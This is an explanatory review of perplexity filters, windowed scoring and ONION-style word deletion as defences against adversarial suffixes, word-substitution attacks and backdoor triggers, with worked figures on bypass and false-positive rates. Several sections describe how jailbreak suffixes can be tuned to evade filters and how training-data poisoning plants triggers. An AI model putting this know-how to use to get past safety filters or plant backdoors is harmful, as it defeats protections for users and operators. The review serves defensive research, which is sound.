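# Perplexity filtering and synonym substitution as inference-time defences against adversarial text: methods, computational cost and bypass rates

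## What the defences measure, what they change and who attacks them

Adversarial text is input that someone has deliberately written or altered to make a language-processing model give a wrong or forbidden output. Developers can respond by retraining the model or by adding a step that processes each text before the model receives it. Perplexity filtering and synonym substitution are two families of the second kind, called inference-time defences because they act when the trained model is in use. A perplexity filter rejects or edits text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Synonym substitution replaces words in the incoming text to try to undo the attacker's word choices.

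### Two targets

The older target is the text classifier, a model that gives each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. *TextDecepter* (2020) gives an example from the IMDB collection of film reviews. The reviewer became "very sad" when watching the film and thought the ending "very poor", and a classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, labelled the review negative. Replacing "sad" with "bleak" and "poor" with "flawed" changed the label to positive, although the complaint is the same to a human reader. The attacker needed to see only the label the classifier returned.

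How common such flips are depends largely on what the attacker is allowed to do. Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). Its attacker can submit texts and read the resulting label and confidence score, but has no access to the model's internals. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and using an average of 166 queries per review. In *HotFlip* (2017), the attacker had full access to a smaller classifier but could swap only one or two words, with strict conditions on the replacements. That attack flipped the labels of 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right.

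The newer target is the chatbot, which its developers have trained to refuse certain requests. The attacker adds an adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string that makes the chatbot comply. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), the suffix induces the model to open its answer with an affirmative phrase and then continue into the harmful content. The string is often nonsense. Finding one takes a lot of computing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the budget of the standard attack at 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models. They also point out that nobody checks a chatbot's input by eye, so the attacker gains little by making the suffix look natural. A doctored film review, however, still has to read like a real one. A defence that looks for improbable text can therefore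 detect a gibberish suffix far more easily than a substituted word such as "bleak".

### Perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

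If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. The average is 1.50, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.50, or about 4.5. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens at each step.

If an attacker replaces the third token with one of probability 0.0001, its term rises from 2.30 to 9.21, the average rises to 3.22, and the perplexity rises to about 25. A filter with a threshold of 10 would catch that. In a 40-token text that also started at a perplexity of 4.5, the same change still adds 6.91 to the sum, but dividing by 40 means the average rises by only 0.17. The perplexity rises to about 5.3, and the text passes the filter. Because a short anomaly has less effect on the average of a long text, some filters score a text in short windows as well as whole.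 This dilution hides one swapped adjective much better than it hides a suffix of twenty improbable tokens.

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a change to a text preserves its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows this with three sentences scored by GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, "This film is bad" about 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" about 1,045. Reversing the meaning raises perplexity far less than a harmless typo does. A perplexity filter will therefore flag harmless typos but miss attacks that use only common words.

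Attackers can also make suffixes fluent. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 harmless prompts with 1,012 prompts from five suffix attacks, some of which optimise for readable text as well as for compliance. On all six chat models, the probability that a random adversarial prompt had a higher perplexity than a random harmless one was within four percentage points of 50%, which is close to chance. This is partly because they chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexities of the three most fluent attacks, but they easily found enough prompts in that range in two ordinary collections of questions and instructions.

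Measuring perplexity takes little compute. A single forward pass, which is one run of a text through a model, gives the probabilities of all the tokens in the text. A filter with its own language model adds one pass of that model per input. The detectors that Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared add no extra pass because they compute the score from the chatbot's own probabilities.

### Synonym sets

A synonym set contains the words that a method treats as interchangeable with a given word. Attackers and defenders both need such sets and mostly build them from the same two kinds of material.

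One source of synonyms is WordNet, a hand-made database of English that groups words by sense. Most words have several senses, and a method that pools them can pick a synonym for the wrong one. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet offers "commend" for the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of pushing for something, so such a method can produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by a well-known WordNet-based attack, which had succeeded on 57% of a set of news items. Only 20% of the swaps matched the sense of the original word.

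Synonyms can also come from a word-embedding space, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A typical method, as *S-GBT* (2026) describes it, takes the *k* nearest neighbours of a word within a set distance. But words that appear in similar contexts need not mean the same thing. People write "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" in the same places, so standard methods put "hot" and "cold" close together, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". Their method, counter-fitting, pushes known antonyms apart and pulls known synonyms together, while keeping the rest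 of the space near its original shape. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", though "afford" is not a synonym.

TextFooler takes up to 50 candidates per word from counter-fitted vectors. These lists contain few antonyms, but the remaining words are not necessarily synonyms. Among 30 counter-fitted neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found on average 1.2 that WordNet lists as a synonym in any sense, and about 27 with no listed relation to it. WordNet defines synonyms narrowly, so some of the 27 may be good replacements. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives an example of a bad substitution, in which a film described as a "waste of time" becomes a "litter of time". Other substitutions are harder to judge. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution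 Attacks in NLP* (2025), three swaps change a classifier's rating of a review from 93% positive to negative. One replaces "masterful" with "proficient", which is weaker praise.

Studies disagree about how often successful attacks preserve a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed, from four methods, do not. Jin and colleagues, however, had earlier reported that their judges gave altered film-review sentences 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Hauser and colleagues asked people to assess individual word swaps, whereas Jin and colleagues showed them whole sentences, where context makes a poor word less noticeable. Either way, some of the "errors" counted in a success rate are texts whose meaning did change. A defence that draws on the same synonym lists can also change meaning, for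 example by writing "litter of time" into an honest customer's review.

### Reject, edit or vote

The simplest response to suspicious text is to reject it when its score exceeds a threshold, but this also rejects text from harmless users whose writing happens to score high.

An editing defence changes the text before letting it through. It may delete improbable words or replace a word with a more common synonym, such as "bleak" with "sad". For chatbots, *Against The Achilles' Heel* describes token erasure, which removes tokens until the harmful request is left without its suffix and a model can recognise it as harmful. Jain and colleagues tried having a second model paraphrase the whole prompt.

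A voting defence makes several altered copies of the text, runs each through the model and returns the majority answer. It relies on most random changes to the attacker's wording breaking the attack. SmoothLLM, a voting defence for chatbots, changes characters at random, and the survey reports that it brought the success rate of the standard suffix attack, which does not account for the defence, below 1%. Each copy needs its own forward pass, so a vote among 25 copies takes 25 passes.

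Some methods combine these responses. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for classifiers that edits the text to decide whether to reject it. The defence masks the words that look most like replacements, runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence shifts a lot.

Other defences change only the training, so at inference the text runs through the model once, unaltered. Most research on protecting text models has taken this approach, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding adversarial examples to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on news topics under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%, with hardly any loss on unaltered text. Some voting methods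 also retrain the model on altered texts, so a separate test is needed to tell how much of their benefit comes from the vote.

### What the attacker knows

A static attacker prepares the text without regard to the defence, usually by attacking the undefended model and keeping whatever works. An adaptive attacker knows of the defence, or can query it, and designs the text to pass it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that, on three chat models, a perplexity filter perfectly separated natural prompts from prompts with static suffixes, but suffixes that the attacker had also optimised against the filter had perplexities far below those of the natural prompts.

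Access is a separate question. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each input token affects the output.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker sends queries and gets probabilities back, as TextFooler does.
- With black-box access to the output only, the attacker sees just the label or the reply, as in the "bleak" and "flawed" example.

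An attacker can have white-box access to a chatbot and still be static towards the filter in front of it, as in Jain and colleagues' first test. Attackers can also adapt without inside access. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against such attackers, who planted instructions in material a model processes, observed the results and revised their attacks. Up to 50% of these attacks succeeded against defences that had held up well against fixed attack strings.

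Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They did not tightly limit computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so these are worst-case figures. They also criticise the common practice of running a standard attack against a defended model without redesigning the attack for that defence. Such an attack responds to the defended model's answers, but it is a weak test of whether the defence would withstand an attacker who has thought about it.

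### What the percentages count

| Measure | Out of | Share that it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unaltered test texts | those the model classifies correctly |
| Accuracy under attack | test texts after the attacker has altered them | those the model still classifies correctly |
| Attack success rate | attempted attacks | those that get the output the attacker wants |
| Bypass rate | adversarial inputs | those the filter lets through |
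| False-positive rate | harmless inputs | those the defence flags |

For classifiers, the attack success rate is roughly the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. In Li and colleagues' test, undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1% under TextFooler, which could change up to 30% of the words. The loss of 75.4 points is about 80% of the clean accuracy, close to the reported success rate of 79.6%.

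An attack's bypass rate can be very different from its success rate against the model. The static suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested succeeded 79% of the time against the chatbot Vicuna without a filter, but none of them passed the filter. When the attacker knew about the filter and also optimised for low perplexity, nearly every prompt passed the version that scores the whole prompt, but success against the models averaged only 32% for suffixes of the same length. An attack must pass the filter and then still work on the model, so if a filter lets through 20% of attacks and half of those work, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time.

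Bypass rates should also be reported with false-positive rates, since a filter that rejects everything has a bypass rate of zero. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) sets the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of 735 real user prompts. At that setting, the filter stopped all the gibberish from one black-box attack but let through a third of the more fluent prompts from another.

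Measuring attacks on chatbots also requires a definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three open-weight models. Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 96.0%. When a language model instead checked whether each reply gave a specific and convincing answer, the rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna that they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English.

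The chance of a successful attack also rises with the number of tries. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight chatbot, 100 times each, in their original wording and with no attack. By the stricter standard, half of the requests got at least one successful answer.

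## Two perplexity filters of 2023 that reject improbable prompts

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), with code to run it, and it became the standard suffix attack. Its suffixes looked like gibberish, so a perplexity filter was the obvious countermeasure, and by September two groups had tried one, in the papers that began perplexity filtering for chatbots. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with a separate small model, while Jain and colleagues used the chatbot's own probabilities.

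Newer attack tools can get past both filters. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) put a filter of Jain and colleagues' type, set to let through 90% of real chat prompts, in front of four chat models. The filter still cut GCG's success rate to zero, from as much as 77% on one model, but it did not reduce the success rates of attacks that write readable text. The detection rates below therefore apply to the attack tools of 2023.

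### Scoring prompts with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas ran the GCG code with its default settings against Vicuna, using 67 forbidden requests, and generated 1,407 attack prompts in 50 hours on one data-centre GPU. The attacker was static and had full access to Vicuna's parameters. Alon and Kamfonas classed a prompt as an attack by its purpose, whether or not it got a chatbot to answer, so they report bypass rates but not success rates.

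GPT-2 gave nearly 90% of these prompts a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a real suffix scored above 200. (A small group scored below 18. Those prompts still carried the placeholder from which the tool starts its search, a repeated punctuation mark. Repetition is easy to predict, and the placeholder doesn't work as an attack, so Alon and Kamfonas set this group aside.)

The comparison set contained 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Two thirds came from one set of written instructions, and the rest included questions about passages, requests about Python code, and 6,994 messages people had typed to GPT-4. Prompts in correct English mostly had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks.

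Part of the reason is that GPT-2 was trained on web pages, mostly in English, and a language model gives low probability to whatever was rare in its training text. Other languages, formulas, program code, misspellings and stray symbols can therefore have high perplexity. Code and mathematics also contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names and constants, that even a human reader couldn't predict from the preceding text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds web addresses to the list.

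Short phrases have high perplexity even when every word is common. The model has little context for its predictions at the start of a text, and a short message has no later, more predictable words to lower the average. For example, if a message has three scored tokens with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, their negative logarithms are 4.61, 6.91 and 9.21. The average is 6.91, which gives a perplexity of 1,000, well inside the range of the GCG prompts. People in a conversation often write "continue", "thanks" or "ok", which make sense only after the earlier messages. Some one-word messages in the GPT-4 conversations had no perplexity score because GPT-2 doesn't predict the first token of a text, and these messages had only one token.

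### Perplexity and length together

A GCG prompt contains a whole request plus a suffix of about twenty tokens, so it is never very short. High perplexity is therefore much more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one, and a single perplexity threshold can't account for this. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

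They compared the classifier with plain thresholds by the F2 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{4 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

Here *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of harmless prompts flagged. In the denominator, a missed attack counts four times as much as a flagged harmless prompt. The best plain perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2% on the test set, and the classifier scored 94.2%.

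The F2 score does not show how many harmless prompts each rule flagged, but the counts can be worked out. Alon and Kamfonas report each score with and without the human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which also contained 359 real suffix attacks and about 26,000 harmless prompts. Only certain counts fit both scores. For the two plain thresholds, rounding in the scores leaves a range of possible counts.

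| Rule | F2 score | Suffix attacks missed, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | at most 7 | about 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | about 20 to 30 | about 30 to 75 |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 4 | 1 |

Raising the perplexity threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Adding prompt length as a second feature almost removed this trade-off in this test. The bypass rate for suffix attacks was 1.1%, with one false alarm. But every suffix attack in the training and test sets came from one tool with its default settings, so the classifier only had to learn the range of perplexity and length that this tool produces. Alon and Kamfonas expected the perplexities to fall if an attacker reconfigured the tool.

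The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. They came from a public collection of 79 prompts whose writers claim to have bypassed GPT-4's safety training. The jailbreaks were ordinary prose, and their perplexities lay among those of the harmless prompts, so no perplexity threshold would have separated them from the harmless prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit published in August 2026, confirms that such a filter does not flag fluent jailbreaks.

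NVIDIA's current NeMo Guardrails software uses the same two quantities. Its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two checks, both based on a larger version of GPT-2. One divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is high. This picks out long, fluent text, the opposite of what a perplexity filter normally looks for, because hand-written jailbreaks tend to be long and fluent. The check doesn't separate them well from other long prompts. At the default setting, it catches 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of the harmless prompts.

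The other check scores the beginning and the end of a prompt separately. It catches 49 of 50 static GCG attacks, but NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50, so the check was certain to catch about 49. Its false-positive rate of 0.04% on harmless prompts is more informative, and it holds only for English. According to the documentation, the check produces significantly more false positives on other languages and on code.

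### Ten-token windows

Jain and colleagues tested five open chatbots of about seven billion parameters each (Vicuna, Falcon, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT), and each chatbot scored its own incoming prompts, without a separate scoring model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so the filter passes every AdvBench request that has no suffix added. The filter is meant to catch suffixes, and the chatbot's safety training has to deal with plainly worded harmful requests. The threshold therefore depends on a single AdvBench request, and harmless prompts play no part in setting it.

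Their other filter splits the prompt into consecutive windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold in the same way, at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench.

Measuring perplexity in windows keeps a long request from masking a short, improbable suffix. For example, a 60-token request whose tokens have an average negative log probability of 3 has a perplexity of 20. Adding a ten-token suffix with an average of 8 raises the average over all 70 tokens to 3.71, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 41. A window that covers exactly the suffix has a perplexity of 2,981.

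If the suffix instead falls half in one window and half in the next, each window averages 5.5, for a perplexity of 245. This can happen because the windows don't overlap. A window that slides one token at a time would always cover the suffix exactly at some point. It would need no further forward pass, but it would check many more windows in each harmless prompt, and one high-scoring window is enough for a false alarm.

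*SCI-Defense* (2026), which protects product-ranking language models against manipulated product descriptions, still uses ten-token windows. One of its checks scores them with GPT-2 but reads only the first 1,024 tokens, so it would not score a string placed after that point.

The best window length varies by model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six chat models, using the mostly fluent suffixes and matched harmless prompts on which whole-prompt perplexity had done no better than chance. Ten tokens worked best on three models, one token on two and fifteen on one. With the best length for each model, the highest-scoring window of a random adversarial prompt outscored that of a random harmless prompt in 77% to 91% of pairs. This is much better than chance but still a poor basis for rejecting prompts. In a test on the smaller Llama 2 model where half of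 all prompts were attacks, 34% to 45% of the flagged prompts were harmless, depending on the window length.

It is also possible to do without a fixed length. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, give every token a mark $c_i$, which is 1 for adversarial and 0 for ordinary, and choose the marks that minimise

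$$-\sum_{i}\big[(1-c_i)\ln p_{0,i} + c_i \ln p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda\sum_{i}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i}c_i$$

In the first sum, $p_{0,i}$ is the token's probability under a language model and $p_{1,i}$ is its probability under a random draw of printable characters. This sum favours a mark of 1 when the token is more probable under the random draw. The term with $\lambda$ adds a penalty wherever the marks switch between 0 and 1, so the method usually marks an unbroken run of odd tokens but not a single odd word in the middle of a sentence. The term with $\mu$ adds a penalty for every marked token. Hu and colleagues' method needs one forward pass of the smallest GPT-2 and no training. Its output also shows where the suspicious stretch lies, so an operator could remove it and keep the rest of the prompt. However, the method relies on improbable tokens, and a fluent suffix has few of them.

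### When the attacker also optimises for low perplexity

Jain and colleagues first tested the filters against a static attacker, who had full access to Vicuna and Guanaco and optimised 20-token suffixes on both. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco, 79% to Vicuna, 70% to Falcon, 12% to MPT and 4% to ChatGLM. The windowed filter blocked every attack, and the whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none of those on the other four chatbots.

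They then ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker knew about the filter. The tool searched for suffixes that would make the chatbot comply and also have low perplexity, with an adjustable weight on perplexity. With that weight at 10%, nearly every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, and about 20% passed the windowed one, which is harder to pass because every stretch of ten tokens must have low perplexity.

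The attack weakened as it became more fluent. Jain and colleagues judged that, with a 10% weight on perplexity, the suffixes worked about as well as no suffix. At higher weights, the chatbots complied less often with the suffix than without it.

Jain and colleagues also tried suffixes shorter than the 20 tokens used above, again with 10% of the weight on perplexity, and these did better. The middle columns of the table give their average rates of passing the filter and of getting the chatbot to comply. The last column multiplies the two rates, which gives the overall success rate if they are independent.

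| Suffix length | Attack success rate without a filter | Bypass rate, ten-token windows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

(For 20 tokens the paper gives a bypass rate of 20% in one place and 17% in another, without explaining the gap.)

A ten-token suffix was best for the attacker on both counts. A shorter suffix adds fewer improbable tokens to the prompt. It also gives the search fewer combinations to cover, so a longer suffix is not necessarily better when the computing budget is fixed. Five tokens, however, may be too few to form a suffix that works.

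Passing the filter and succeeding as an attack are probably not independent. The two goals compete, so the suffixes that pass may well be the weaker ones, in which case the true combined rate for ten tokens would be below 17%. It can't be above 32%, because at most 32% of the suffixes passed the filter. The success rates should also be discounted somewhat. Jain and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and Nguyen and colleagues later found that this kind of measure overcounts badly. Some chatbots also complied often without any suffix. Guanaco, for example, complied with 31% of the requests.

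Even so, the ten-token result counts against Jain and colleagues' claim that the filter succeeds against an attacker with full knowledge of it. A third of the ten-token suffixes passed the filter, and the attack differed from the 20-token one only in suffix length, which any attacker could try changing.

### Harmless prompts and the base rate

To measure false positives, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set for chatbots. On average, 93.7% of these prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one, but the rates varied widely between chatbots. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the prompts when ChatGLM scored them and 16% when Guanaco did. With ChatGLM, the windowed filter flagged fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter, which is possible because each filter has its own threshold.

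These rates are much higher than the roughly 1% that a GPT-2 threshold of 400 gave on Alon and Kamfonas' ordinary prompts, though the comparison is loose because the prompts and scoring models differ. A likely cause is that Jain and colleagues set their thresholds just high enough to pass every prompt in AdvBench, which consists of short, plainly worded English requests. Such a threshold can easily be too low for prompts that contain code or lists of numbers.

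Whether 9% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 10 prompts in 100,000 carry an adversarial suffix. The other 99,990 are harmless, and at a false-positive rate of 8.9% the windowed filter flags about 8,900 of them. It catches at most 10 attacks. So about one flagged prompt in 890 is an attack, and that is with a static attacker and perfect detection. In general, if *r* is the share of prompts that are attacks,

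$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r \cdot \text{detection rate}}{r \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-r)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

When *r* is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In this example, raising detection from 80% to 100% would catch only two more attacks, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would prevent about 8,800 harmless prompts from being rejected. One in eleven rejected prompts would then be an attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) evaluates jailbreak detectors at false-positive rates of that order because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks.

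Nobody knows the value of *r* for a given service, and 10 in 100,000 is only an illustration. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite figures of 3% to 10% for toxic and unsafe prompts in large chat logs, but only some of those can contain optimised suffixes. If 3% of all prompts contained such suffixes and the windowed filter caught every one, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

A user who sends ten prompts, each with an 8.9% chance of rejection, has about a 60% chance of having at least one rejected. In practice, the rejections would be spread unevenly across users. Someone who writes plain English might never have a prompt rejected, while a programmer, or someone writing in a language that is scarce in the scoring model's training data, could have prompts rejected very often.

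Other kinds of detector do better on the same test set. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran three of them on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged 11 prompts (1.4%), and two detectors that examine a chatbot's internal computations flagged one each. The last two rates are low partly because those detectors use permissive rules, which also let more attacks through.

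Jain and colleagues accept that rejecting one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggest that a service could instead pass flagged prompts to another defence, such as the paraphrasing they also tested, or use the flags to identify malicious users over time. A false alarm would then mean some extra computation or a slightly worse answer, but the user would still get a reply. Attacks are so rare, however, that a moderator reading the flagged prompts would go through hundreds of harmless ones for each attack.

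### Did the filter work, or did the attack tool fail?

A filter this simple would not have lasted in computer vision, where most research on adversarial inputs had taken place. An attacker there can change pixel values by tiny amounts and compute which changes serve several goals at once, so evading a detector as well adds little difficulty. Jain and colleagues write that one would expect an optimiser to satisfy such a combined objective quickly for images. GCG did not do so for text, which they attribute to its weakness as an optimiser.

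Jain and colleagues attribute this to text being made of separate tokens. An attack can't move a word slightly towards another word. It has to swap whole tokens and run the model to see the effect, which is why GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical attack on an image classifier. Half a million model evaluations are barely enough to meet one goal, so meeting a second, conflicting goal takes too many. They said that better text optimisers might soon change this, or might not.

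The argument is convincing, and Alon and Kamfonas' data already contained the best evidence for it. The filter itself would be the obstacle only if no text could be both fluent and effective. Alon and Kamfonas' 79 handwritten jailbreaks have ordinary perplexities, and if even a few of them work as their writers claim, then some texts do pass the filter and succeed, and GCG just failed to find one. Later attack tools, which search among fluent texts from the start, do find them.

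Jain and colleagues also argue that it is too strict to test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it, because a company can keep both its chatbot's parameters and its filter secret. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID rely on secret parameters too. This may be a fair point for paraphrasing, since the attacker has to guess how an unknown model will reword the prompt. Secrecy helps a perplexity filter much less, because text that is probable under one language model is usually probable under others. An attacker who doesn't know the scoring model or the threshold can therefore measure perplexity with any open model and aim for the level of normal prose. The people who wrote the 79 jailbreaks presumably did so without considering perplexity.

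## ONION and its successors: editing out improbable words

If a defence deletes suspicious words instead of rejecting the whole text, the user loses only a word or two to a false alarm. The best-known defence of this kind, *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), predates the chatbot filters and aims to protect text classifiers against backdoors.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by inserting the trigger into a small share of the training texts and changing their labels. If a few hundred negative film reviews contain the same meaningless two-letter word and are labelled "positive", the classifier learns that this word means "positive". Someone who downloads the model is unlikely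 to notice, because its accuracy on ordinary text hardly changes.

A word-substitution attack needs no access to the training. It exploits mistakes that a normally trained classifier already makes, and the attacker has to search for new swaps for every text. A backdoor attacker tampers with the training once, and the same trigger then works on almost any text without further queries. A swapped word at least resembles the one it replaced, whereas nearly all the backdoor triggers known in 2020 were words or sentences inserted without regard to the surrounding text. Qi and colleagues expected such insertions to be easy to detect with a language model.

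### Leave-one-out scoring

ONION processes each text before the classifier sees it. It first uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the whole text, $p_0$. Then it removes the first word, computes the perplexity of the rest, puts the word back, and does the same with every other word. If $p_i$ is the perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the text becomes much more fluent without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and sends the remaining text to the classifier.

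In a hypothetical example, the sentence "The acting is zq superb", where "zq" is the trigger, might have a perplexity of 400.

| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| acting | 390 | 10 |
| is | 450 | −50 |
| zq | 60 | 340 |
| superb | 380 | 20 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "zq". With a threshold of 0, it also deletes "acting" and "superb", leaving the classifier only "The is". Qi and colleagues therefore tune the threshold on ordinary texts, choosing the lowest value that doesn't hurt accuracy. If they have no such texts, they use 0.

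A text of *n* words needs *n* + 1 forward passes of GPT-2, one for the whole text and one for each deletion. Each deletion needs its own pass because removing a word changes the context of every word after it. Running GPT-2 once and deleting the words with the lowest probabilities would take less compute, but it would delete improbable words that make their successors predictable. For example, "Buenos" is improbable in most places but makes "Aires" almost certain, so deleting only "Buenos" would not make the text more fluent.

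### Results on classifiers

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film-review sentences, tweets and news items, with BERT and an older type of network as the classifiers. The attackers controlled the training but did not adapt their attacks to ONION. On average across the tests, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by 0.99 points.

The average combines results that differ widely by trigger. For BERT on film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 40%, but that of an inserted sentence only from 100% to 76%. Lowering the threshold to 0 cut the rare-word rate to 16% but did not reduce the inserted-sentence rate any further.

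ONION deleted the rare-word trigger from 690 of the 912 film reviews that contained one. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222. The classifier still gave the attacker's label to 18% of the 690, though some of these must be ordinary mistakes, since it also got 9% of unaltered reviews wrong.

ONION also deletes harmless words, mostly rare ones. It deleted "soccer", which had a suspicion score of 86.90, from the sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting". A real trigger in another review scored 86.88, so any threshold low enough to remove that trigger would also have removed "soccer".

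The damage to clean accuracy may be larger than Qi and colleagues state. ONION left 1,297 of 1,821 clean reviews untouched, and BERT classified 90.3% of those correctly. For the 524 reviews that lost at least one word, the accuracies they list work out at 81.7%. Together that makes 87.8%, but they give 89.95% as the overall figure. Without ONION it was 90.88%, so the loss on this dataset is either about one point or about three. (The reviews that lost words may also have been harder to begin with, since they contained more rare words.)

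ONION's scoring method is weak against sentence triggers, because deleting one word from a five-word trigger leaves the other four and may make the text less fluent. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used ONION's scores to reject texts, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless ones. On film-review sentences, the bypass rate was 17% for rare-word triggers and 100% for sentence triggers. The paper's own detector, which measures how far a text lies from normal texts inside the classifier, let through 0.3% of the sentence triggers and needs only one pass.

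Qi and colleagues also tried deleting several words at once, using a genetic algorithm to search for the combination that lowers perplexity most, but they kept the simple version of ONION. For BERT on news items, the genetic algorithm cut the success rate of sentence triggers by 91 points, compared with 63 for the simple version. However, it took much longer, lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points instead of 1.1, and helped little on film reviews.

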